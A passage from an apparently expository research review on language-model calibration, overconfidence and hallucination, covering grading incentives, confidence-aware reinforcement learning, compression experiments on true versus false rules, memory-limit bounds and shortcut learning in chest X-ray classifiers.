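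*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 = 0.6 points on average. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess gains 0.6 points on average. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

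| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (costs 1) | *t* = 0.75 (costs 3) | *t* = 0.9 (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions with four options. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets ten more right and scores 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the first still scores 60, but the second scores −20.

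The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much overconfidence the incentive has caused. Developers do not train models on every test they report, but they do train them with right-or-wrong grading in one common kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to questions with checkable solutions, and training makes the correct answers more likely.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, measured how this affects stated confidence. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and asked them to state the probability that each answer was right. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training.

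| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training problems | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 0.162 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.248 | 0.400 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.298 | 0.418 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.887 | 0.942 |

Calibration got worse in all eight comparisons, though only slightly for the smaller model on mathematics. On the mathematics test, confidence also nearly stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. After training, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence in 50% of pairs for the smaller model and 53% for the larger, where chance would give 50%.

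In a similar experiment, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that right-or-wrong training slightly improved average ECE on eight mathematics tests, from 0.344 to 0.315, but worsened it on eight tests of other kinds, from 0.469 to 0.515. The reward in both experiments ignored the stated confidence, so training gave the models no incentive to keep it accurate. The results therefore don't establish that the models learned to bluff.

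### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They compared five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4), with six chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1). The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, judging whether a supplied answer is true, and predicting lifespans.

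Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and all but the smallest Llama were underconfident on the science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty is enough to produce it. A model that always gave 80% confidence would be 20 points overconfident on questions it got right 60% of the time, and 15 points underconfident on those it got right 95% of the time. The overall gap of nine points therefore depends partly on how many of the questions were hard.

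Their lifespan test, LifeEval, controls difficulty more precisely. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare this estimate with US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

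| LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with probability of being right | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Michael and colleagues give the two correlations while discussing LifeEval, so they probably apply only to that test. The reasoning models and the chat models made almost equally good guesses, and the best possible score was 56.8%. Their difference in calibration therefore has little to do with how much they knew about lifespans, which supports the idea that confidence has causes other than knowledge. It does not show that reasoning caused the difference, because the chat models include older and smaller systems and the developers trained the two groups differently.

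### Does more reasoning help?

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* by varying the amount of reasoning within the same model. They asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious or of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Models gave an estimate and a range they were 95% sure contained the true value. They tested nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at up to three levels of effort, and two models without extended reasoning.

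The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More effort made the ranges somewhat wider but did not significantly improve how often they contained the true value, and it had no consistent effect on accuracy. Some comparisons between effort levels are unreliable because models did not answer the same questions at each level. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions at low effort because it used up its token budget first.

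Hobor and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning limit increased, while confidence stayed high.

These results are compatible with the reasoning models' good performance on LifeEval, because the tasks call for different kinds of judgement. In LifeEval, no one knows when a particular person will die, but the distribution of ages at death is public knowledge, so a model can calculate how much of it lies within ten years of a guess. The share of Germans who are conscientious is a single fixed number, and to give a good range for it, a model has to judge how wrong its own estimate might be. On questions about the health of Americans, for instance, the median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%, and a narrow range around an estimate that is too low will miss the true value. Step-by-step reasoning can help with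 the LifeEval calculation, but it doesn't supply the facts a model lacks when estimating a fixed number.

Hobor and colleagues tested a simple correction. They used 30% of the questions to measure how far the true values fell from the estimates relative to the width of the ranges, then rescaled the ranges on the other 70%. Most ranges then contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Like temperature scaling, this correction requires questions from the same source with known answers.

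### The same answer under another name

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gave the answer, not only on what the model knows about the question.

They first measured the effect of instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average ECE was 0.06 before instruction tuning and 0.19 afterwards. It rose to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format, which divides the text into turns by a user and an assistant. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points in all. OpenAI had published a similar result in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the ECE of one of its models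 on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before this stage of training to 0.074 after it.

In the main experiment, the researchers wrote each of the four options into the conversation in turn, once as the assistant's reply and once in the user's message. They measured in three ways how confident the model was that the option was correct: from the probability it gave to the word "true", as a percentage, and on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher when the option was in the assistant's reply. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

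Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and 198% to 315% when they came from the assistant. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence but does not remove it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model in effect treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers had chosen the answers, and the model would not have given most of them. The wording of the percentage question also differed between versions, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the gap. The result is still strong evidence for the fourth view, because confidence changed a good deal while the question and the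 proposed answer stayed the same.

### Training that rewards accurate confidence

If right-or-wrong rewards leave confidence to drift, a developer can include confidence in the reward. The best-known method is RLCR, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani and colleagues (2025). The model states a confidence *c* with each answer, and its reward is

*z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model gets the best expected reward by stating its real chance of being right. With a 60% chance, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, and stating 0.99 earns 0.21. The first term is necessary because, without it, a model could earn the maximum by giving answers it knew to be wrong with a confidence of zero.

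In Finlay and colleagues' experiments, a version of RLCR reduced ECE on the mathematics test from 0.208 to 0.092 for the smaller model and from 0.137 to 0.029 for the larger. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state its confidence twice. The target for the first estimate, given before the model starts to reason, is the share of its attempts at the question that succeed. The target for the second, given after the answer, is whether that answer is right. The second estimate had an ECE of 0.028 for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger, though accuracy was one or two percentage points lower than with right-or-wrong training.

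The mathematics results look slightly better than they should, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test to choose which saved version of each model to report. Low ECE can also mislead here, as elsewhere. One rival method reached an ECE of 0.023 on the larger model, even though its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues identified an obstacle to this kind of training. Models almost always report high confidence before it begins, and fewer than 5% of the answers the researchers examined had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model produces, so a model that almost never reports 30% confidence gets almost no chance to learn when it should. The researchers proved that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model reports that value less often. After RLCR training,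 average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, although accuracy was 39.1% lower.

Before reinforcement learning, they teach the model to use a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and the targets average 0.6, the success rate. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. With RLCR, this reduced average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

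### Calibrated on mathematics, overconfident on facts

Even with this improvement, calibration error was twice as high on unfamiliar subjects as on mathematics. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, report a much larger gap. They used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems, then tested it on mathematics competitions and factual questions.

| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after |
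|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics) | 80.6% | 0.338 | 0.080 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 28.3% | 0.789 | 0.141 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25.7% | 0.735 | 0.599 |
| NQ (facts) | 12.6% | 0.873 | 0.730 |

The hard-easy effect alone cannot explain this, even though the model got few of the factual questions right. Its accuracy was about the same on AIME 2025 and TriviaQA, and its calibration was about equally bad on both before training, but training removed most of the calibration error on AIME 2025 and little of it on TriviaQA.

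Zhang and colleagues write that calibration transfers poorly in both directions, but their figures show poor transfer only from mathematics to factual questions. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on factual questions, its average ECE on five mathematics tests fell from 0.58 to 0.23, compared with 0.25 for a copy trained on mathematics. This may be because a model gets many factual questions wrong and so has more practice in stating low confidence, which would fit the obstacle that Wang and colleagues describe.

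Other results show that the size of the shift matters. CALIBER's larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA's science questions as on mathematics, with an ECE of 0.025. On SimpleQA, where it answered 5% of questions correctly, its ECE was 0.399.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TTCL, adapts a model to new questions without using the correct answers. It samples 32 answers to each question and trains the model to state a confidence equal to the share of samples that agree with its answer. This reduced the ECE on NQ from 0.730 to 0.290. The method works to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary, as the three birthdays did. A model that relies on a shortcut may give the same wrong answer all 32 times, and the method would then train it to state full confidence in that answer.

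A reward for accurate confidence, like any other training signal, reflects only the training questions. A model earns the most by stating its chance of being right on those questions. If the cow classifier were trained with this reward on pictures where the background indicates the right answer 90% of the time, it would state 90% confidence, and it would still do so for cows on a beach. Training and grading can explain why confidence exceeds accuracy on familiar questions, but not why accuracy falls on unfamiliar ones while confidence stays the same.

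Confidence is itself a prediction, and a model may base it on a shortcut. A solution that proceeds smoothly to a whole number might be a good sign that a mathematics answer is right, but fluent text is weak evidence that a date is correct. This conjecture would explain why calibration learned on mathematics failed on factual questions. An experimenter could test it by giving a calibrated model smooth but faulty solutions and checking whether its confidence falls.

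## Does pressure to compress favour true rules over false ones?

Three of the four views depend on the answer. If learners pick up shortcuts because they compress too little, more pressure to compress should move them towards the true rule, and a good enough compressor would need little else. If compression cannot show which regularities will last, a short, consistent false rule should do as well as a true one. Marty and colleagues' ideal compressor falls between these two positions because it adopts the true rule only when that rule saves more bits than it takes to state.

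Language models offer a direct test. The log loss they minimise is the length of their training text in an ideal code, and that text often contains contradictory answers to the same question. If compression favours truth, a model should learn to assign a higher probability to the correct answer even when a wrong one is equally common.

### The same problems, solved correctly and wrongly

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. For 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, the correct answer is 2*x* + 15. A random error might give 2*x* + 11,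 while the false rule always gives 2*x* + 5.

The design came from the idea of description length. A model has to memorise random errors one by one, but it can store a false rule once and apply it to every problem. Pressure to compress should therefore favour correct solutions over random errors, but it should not favour a true rule over a false one of about the same length.

Researchers usually test for a preference for true rules by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This overstates the preference. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which of ten possible errors goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for it over the ten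 errors combined.

Krestnikov's corrected measure adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program generating the corpus could have made:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(each possible error))

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Pairwise test, random errors | Corrected share, random errors | Corrected share, one false rule |
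|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions are 9 points above neutral on the corrected measure and 37 points above it on the pairwise test. A second corpus with a different error generator gave almost the same share, 59.4%. Small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, which lowers their shares, so a low share doesn't mean that they prefer errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

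Correct solutions had no advantage over a single false rule at any size. Their shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter texts tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were 46.7% to 49.3%. Wikipedia paragraphs gave the same result when one fixed substitution changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The true paragraph won 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

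Even the preference for correct solutions over random errors is hard to explain by compression. Half of the solutions in this corpus are wrong, so a perfect compressor would give the correct ones a share of 50%. The actual share of 59% makes compression slightly worse, because encoding whether a solution is correct then takes an average of 1.024 bits instead of 1.

Part of the nine points may also come from the measure, which ignores wrong solutions that the generator could not have produced. If a model gave 50% to the correct solution, 35% to the possible errors and 15% to other wrong solutions, the correct solution's measured share would be 59% even though the model had no preference for truth. Krestnikov recommends recording absolute probabilities in any rerun of a later experiment, and those probabilities would also settle this question.

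Random errors harmed the models' written answers less than a false rule did. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and models trained on a false rule solved 35.5%. A preference for truth isn't needed to explain this gap either. If ten different errors each appear 5% of the time, a correct answer that appears 50% of the time is still the most common, whereas a single false answer that appears 50% of the time is just as common as the correct one. When a false rule was more common than the true one, it usually won. In the smallest models, it won 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed it, and 90% when 80% did.

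### Two failed tests of the mechanism

Krestnikov designed two experiments to show that compression caused the preference for correct solutions, but neither showed this. One used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random for each wrong solution. A compressor then has to store which rule applies to each problem, so the false solutions should take more space and the preference for correct ones should grow. With two false rules instead of one, the pairwise score rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, but the corrected share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten, the pairwise score was 90.1% and the corrected share 38.7%.

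The other experiment made a single false rule longer. The rule multiplied two numbers correctly and then added a constant from a fixed table, which had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. If models prefer the shorter of two rules, the share of correct solutions should rise as the table gets larger.

| Constants in the false rule (86 million parameters) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share against the one error in the corpus | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
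| Share against all errors the rule could produce | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The first row rises because a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the constants, so each wrong answer gets less. The second row corrects for this and does not rise. An earlier version of the paper presented the experiment with several rules as its main evidence for compression. Krestnikov has withdrawn that claim and now describes compression as a motivation for the work rather than something measured in it.

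The rule with one constant is an exception to the general result. It is a single consistent false rule whose solutions are as long as the correct ones, yet models of every size favoured the correct solutions. The correct solutions' share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Compression might explain this, because the false rule is the true rule plus an extra step and is therefore slightly longer. But adding more constants made the rule longer still without raising the share of correct solutions. Krestnikov notes that the rule corrupts only the first multiplication in a solution and leaves the other steps correct, but has no tested explanation.

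### False answers that a model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov kept the same possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and changed the method of choosing among them. In one corpus the choice was random. In others it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, or on the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers. The table gives the corrected share for a model with 474 million parameters.

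| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a rule using every number in the problem, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| By three digits | 48.8% |
| By two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The false answers did best when the model could most easily predict them. The contrast between random and one-digit choices appeared at all five model sizes, up to 3.08 billion parameters. An ideal compressor could also use the rule that depended on every number, because that rule is short and deterministic. But no model learned it, so its false answers did no better than random ones. A short rule therefore helped the false answers only when the model could learn it.

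The 43.4% share doesn't prove that the model preferred the false system. The model may instead have become less confident in its arithmetic, and the saved results can't distinguish these explanations. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selected. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems. A predictable choice takes fewer bits to store, so the result is compatible with a preference for whatever compresses better, true or false.

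The paper is a single-author preprint, and its largest models are far smaller than commercial ones. It is still the most careful test so far, and its results are evidence against the idea that compression alone leads models to favour true rules over false ones. In nearly every case, a false rule that a model could learn did about as well as the true one, or better.

### When memory is too small for the facts

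Limited memory also creates pressure to compress. Three papers from 2026 use rate-distortion theory or related mathematics to work out what a model loses when it cannot store everything. Rate-distortion theory studies the fewest bits needed to store data when some mistakes are allowed.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider a learner that answers questions from memory. Each question has *K* possible answers, and the correct ones are random, so no fact helps to predict another. If the learner may be wrong about a fraction *D* of the facts it has seen, it needs at least

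log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

bits per fact, where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*).

Suppose there are 1,000 such facts with four possible answers each. Storing them all takes 2 bits per fact, or 2,000 bits. If the learner has only 1,000 bits, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.9%. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, and 1,000 bits can distinguish only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Each stored list must therefore stand in for about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and a group that large must include lists that differ from the stored one in about 189 of the 1,000 answers.

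Simpler methods do much worse than the 18.9% limit. A learner that stored half of the facts exactly and guessed the rest would get 37.5% wrong. However, the limit applies to a learner that has to answer every question. If this learner could answer "I don't know" for the half it had not stored, it would make no errors.

Now suppose the facts come in pairs, and a known relation gives one member of each pair from the other. The learner needs to store only 500 base facts at 2 bits each, so it can avoid all errors with 1,000 bits. Limited memory therefore strongly favours a learner that finds the relation.

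This advantage comes from the relation's regularity, not its truth. If half of the statements in the training data were false but followed from the base facts by a consistent rule, the saving would be the same. If the relation failed for 50 of the 500 pairs, listing those exceptions and their answers would take about 310 more bits. A learner with only 1,000 bits could store the base facts, apply the relation everywhere and get only the 50 exceptions wrong, an error rate of 5%. That is far below 18.9%, but the errors now come from applying a mostly true rule where it fails.

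The bound also covers facts that the learner has not seen, which it has to guess. If *M* of *N* facts appeared in training and the memory holds *B* bits,

error rate ≥ (*M*/*N*) × δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

where δ is the lowest possible error rate at that many bits per fact. If the 1,000 facts were half of a set of 2,000, the overall error rate would be at least 47%. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about birthdays concerns facts that training has barely covered, whereas the first term here applies even to facts that the learner has seen many times.

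Wang and colleagues looked for these effects in real models by teaching them random facts with ten possible answers. They used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts grew. The rise began later when there were more additional weights, and also when many questions depended on a few base facts. These results match the theory's predictions only in direction, because no one knows how many bits of memory a given number of additional weights provides.

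### When these errors are confident

A learner that makes errors because its memory is limited need not be overconfident. In the 1,000-fact case, a learner with the best possible code is right about 81% of the time, and it would be calibrated if it gave each answer with 81% confidence.

A different result applies when a model has to judge whether a claim is true. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume a fixed set of random facts that is much smaller than the set of plausible claims. The model has seen every fact in training, and every other claim is false, so missing data cannot cause errors. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, which is scored by log loss.

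One might expect a model with too little memory to be moderately confident about everything. Guo and Li prove that the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high confidence, give most false claims a confidence of zero, and give the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. The fraction *q* of false claims in this last group depends only on memory:

bits per fact = log₂(1/*q*)

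For example, suppose a program computes a 10-bit fingerprint from the wording of any claim, and its memory returns the matching fingerprint for every true one. Each false claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching by luck, and the program can't tell the ones that match from facts. With 1,000 facts among a billion plausible claims, nearly a million false claims would match. Avoiding all of these errors would take about 21 bits per fact, and more as the set of plausible claims grows.

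A stricter threshold does not help because the model assigns the same confidence to the false claims as to the facts, so any threshold that rejects the false claims also rejects every fact.

The shared confidence depends on the memory and the training. If training gives facts and false claims equal weight, the formula implies a confidence of 1/(1 + *q*). With 1 bit per fact, half of the false claims share a confidence of 67% with the facts. With 10 bits, about one in a thousand shares a confidence of 99.9%. More memory makes these errors rarer but more confident. The model is calibrated on an equal mix of facts and false claims, but badly overconfident when false claims are much more common, as they are among all plausible claims.

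Guo and Li trained very small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theorem predicts, some false strings received the same high confidence as the true ones. The scores were more spread out than in the ideal solution, but the networks needed only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion parameters on random identification numbers and real book numbers gave similar results, at 14% to 22% above the minimum. Putting more weight on recognising facts sharply increased the number of confident errors.

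The theorem concerns arbitrary facts and does not apply to claims that a rule can decide. For example, a model can reject a false sum by doing the addition, without having stored a list of true sums.

### Rules and facts compete for memory

Most knowledge combines rules with arbitrary facts. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about families implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother, but no rule could have supplied the names. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, divide what a model retains from its training data into three parts:

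total information = rules + facts that the rules don't determine + which examples were in the training set

The last part is no use for telling true claims from false ones. It records only which examples the model happened to see, and a large amount of it can be a sign of overfitting. If the total is limited, information about rules and training examples leaves less room for facts. Xu and colleagues prove that a model that accepts every true fact must also accept at least a certain share of false ones, again assuming that true facts are rare among plausible claims. In bits, the bound is

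share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(total − rules − examples) / number of facts)

If a model uses all of its 10,000 bits to store 1,000 facts, the share of false claims it accepts is at least 1 in 1,024. If rules take up 3,000 bits and information about training examples takes up 2,000, only 5 bits remain for each fact, and the share is at least 1 in 32. A model can therefore learn every rule correctly and do as well on new examples as on its training data, but still accept many false claims about arbitrary facts.

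This seems to conflict with the case of the paired facts, where a rule saved memory, because that case left out the memory needed to store the rule. If the rule took 100 bits, 900 would remain for the 500 base facts, and the minimum error rate would be 2.4% instead of zero. That is still much better than the 18.9% without the rule. A rule that covers only a few facts might save less memory than it takes up.

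Xu and colleagues tested the competition between rules and facts with small networks that learned invented family-style relations. They kept the numbers of training facts the same and increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. At a given size, networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false facts, and larger networks accepted fewer. The measure is sensitive to outliers, because it counts every false claim that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact. The experiment did not measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts. Because all of its rules were true, it does not show whether models favour true rules over false ones.

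### An experiment that could settle the question

The best remaining argument for the compression view is that true statements are consistent with one another. A false rule for expanding brackets takes no more space to store than the true one if no other text depends on it. If other passages contain checks of its results, a compressor has to store every failed check as an exception. When Krestnikov added such checks to some problems, correct solutions won between 60.5% and 70.9% of comparisons with a consistent false rule, up from about half. But this result comes only from the pairwise test, which had exaggerated the earlier results.

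A larger experiment could start from the method of *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which further trained language models on biographies of invented people. The biographies of 1,000 people contained conflicting details and those of another 1,000 did not. A matching corpus left out one side of each conflict. Invented people are more useful than arithmetic here because a large model has already learned to multiply, so a preference for correct answers might come from its earlier training.

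In the larger version, each person would have two equally common biographies. Other documents about employers, schools and towns would refer to both biographies equally often, since otherwise the experiment would only test frequency again. The documents that support the "true" biography would all fit together, while those that support the false one would need exceptions. The experimenters would vary the number of exceptions independently of how easily a model can predict the false details. They would train models of several sizes, including some far larger than 3 billion parameters, and record the absolute probability of every possible answer.

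A good compressor will reproduce the even split for the biographies themselves, so the test questions should ask about consequences that no document states. If compression favours truth, models should reason from the consistent version more often as the other version needs more exceptions, and the models that compress the corpus best should do so most. If the models instead follow whichever version is easier to predict, however many exceptions it needs, better compression will not be enough to keep them from learning a false rule.

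## Is abstract structure missing from models, or present and unused?

A model that gives a wrong answer in unfamiliar conditions may have no representation of the rule, or it may have one but base its answer on something else. GPT-4o, for instance, already had knowledge of each number's properties but largely failed the number game until a prompt listed them.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the structure is missing, a developer needs to change what the network learns, for example by training it on data in which the shortcut fails or by using a different network design. If the structure is present but unused, the developer can keep what the network has learned and change how it uses that knowledge to produce an answer, which usually takes less data and computing.

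It is easier to prove that a model has abstract structure than to prove that it lacks it. If a model starts answering correctly after a change that teaches it nothing new about the task, it must already have had what it needed. If it still answers incorrectly, that doesn't prove the structure is missing, because another way of reading out the answer might have worked.

### The drain on the X-ray

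Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain to let trapped air escape. The drain shows up on X-rays, so a network trained to find collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain instead. Kina and Petersen studied this shortcut using training images in which 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients.

With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, 75% of those with a drain are ill, compared with 25% of those without one. Training with log loss pushes a network's average score for each group it can tell apart toward that group's rate of illness. The network therefore starts from about 0.75 for patients with a drain and 0.25 for those without, then adjusts the score based on whatever else it finds in the picture.

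A standard formula removes this starting point. It converts a score *r*, from a group where the rate of illness is π, into the score the same evidence would justify at a common rate π*:

new score = *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* = *r* × π*/π and *b* = (1 − *r*) × (1 − π*)/(1 − π)

Suppose a patient with a drain has a score of 0.75, and the common rate is 50%. Then *a* = 0.75 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25 × 0.5/0.25 = 0.5, so the new score is 0.50. The original score only restated how often patients with drains are ill and held no evidence about this patient, even though it looked like a fairly confident diagnosis.

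| Patient | Rate of illness in group | Score | Score at a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Drain | 75% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| No drain | 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last two patients swap places. The patient with the drain had the higher score, even though the rest of that patient's picture counted against a collapsed lung and the rest of the other patient's picture counted in favour of one.

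Kina and Petersen measured this effect with AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. They calculated it separately for cases that fit the shortcut (ill patients with drains and healthy ones without) and cases that contradict it (ill patients without drains and healthy ones with them). A model that used only the drain would have an AUROC of 1 on the first kind and 0 on the second.

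They then recalibrated each group separately, weighting the examples so that ill and healthy patients counted equally. This has the same aim as the formula. They tried it on DenseNet-121, a network they trained in full on these X-rays, and on two large pretrained models, whose weights they kept fixed while training a small classifier on top.

| Network | Cases that fit, before | After | Cases that contradict, before | After |
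|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Kina and Petersen write that recalibration raised both of DenseNet's figures to 0.73, but in their results the first one fell. The two figures are now equal, which suggests that the drain no longer favoured either kind of case. Both are well above 0.5, so the network had found real signs of illness. Recalibration could only convert scores that the network had already produced, so those signs were already in the scores, hidden by the larger effect of the drain.

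After the correction, the pretrained models performed better on cases that contradict the shortcut than on cases that fit it. The correction may have gone too far, or an untreated collapsed lung may be easier to see than one that a drain has begun to relieve. The lower performance on cases that fit the shortcut matters less than it seems, because a patient with a drain has usually been diagnosed already.

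Each test set had only 100 images. If each AUROC was computed from 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, a value of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is much larger than that, but differences of a few hundredths between methods could be due to chance.

Recalibration also requires someone to record which patients have a drain each time the model is used, so it works only against shortcuts people have already identified. A visible sign of a collapsed lung is a relevant feature, but it is simpler than a representation of rules or relations. The experiment is good evidence that a network can contain the right information and still base its answer on a shortcut, but we learn little from it about abstraction.

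### Retraining the last layer

An earlier result supports the same conclusion. The last layer of a network adds up features that the earlier layers have computed, so a network could compute the right features but weight them badly. In 2023 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small balanced set. For the cow classifier, the balanced set would show cows and camels each as often on sand as on grass. They found that this retraining could restore robustness, which implies that the frozen layers had computed features of the animal as well as the background.

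In a comparison by Kina and Petersen, last-layer retraining raised DenseNet's AUROC to only 0.45 on cases that contradict the shortcut, and results varied considerably over ten runs. They suggest that retraining the last layer is unnecessary. But the comparison was uneven because recalibration used the drain status of every test patient. Last-layer retraining needs these labels only for the balanced set, and the finished model works without them.

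Recalibrating DenseNet's scores also gave a better combined result than any method that changed how the network was trained. If the network had failed to learn the signs of illness, changing its training should have helped more than adjusting its scores.

### What a probe can and cannot show

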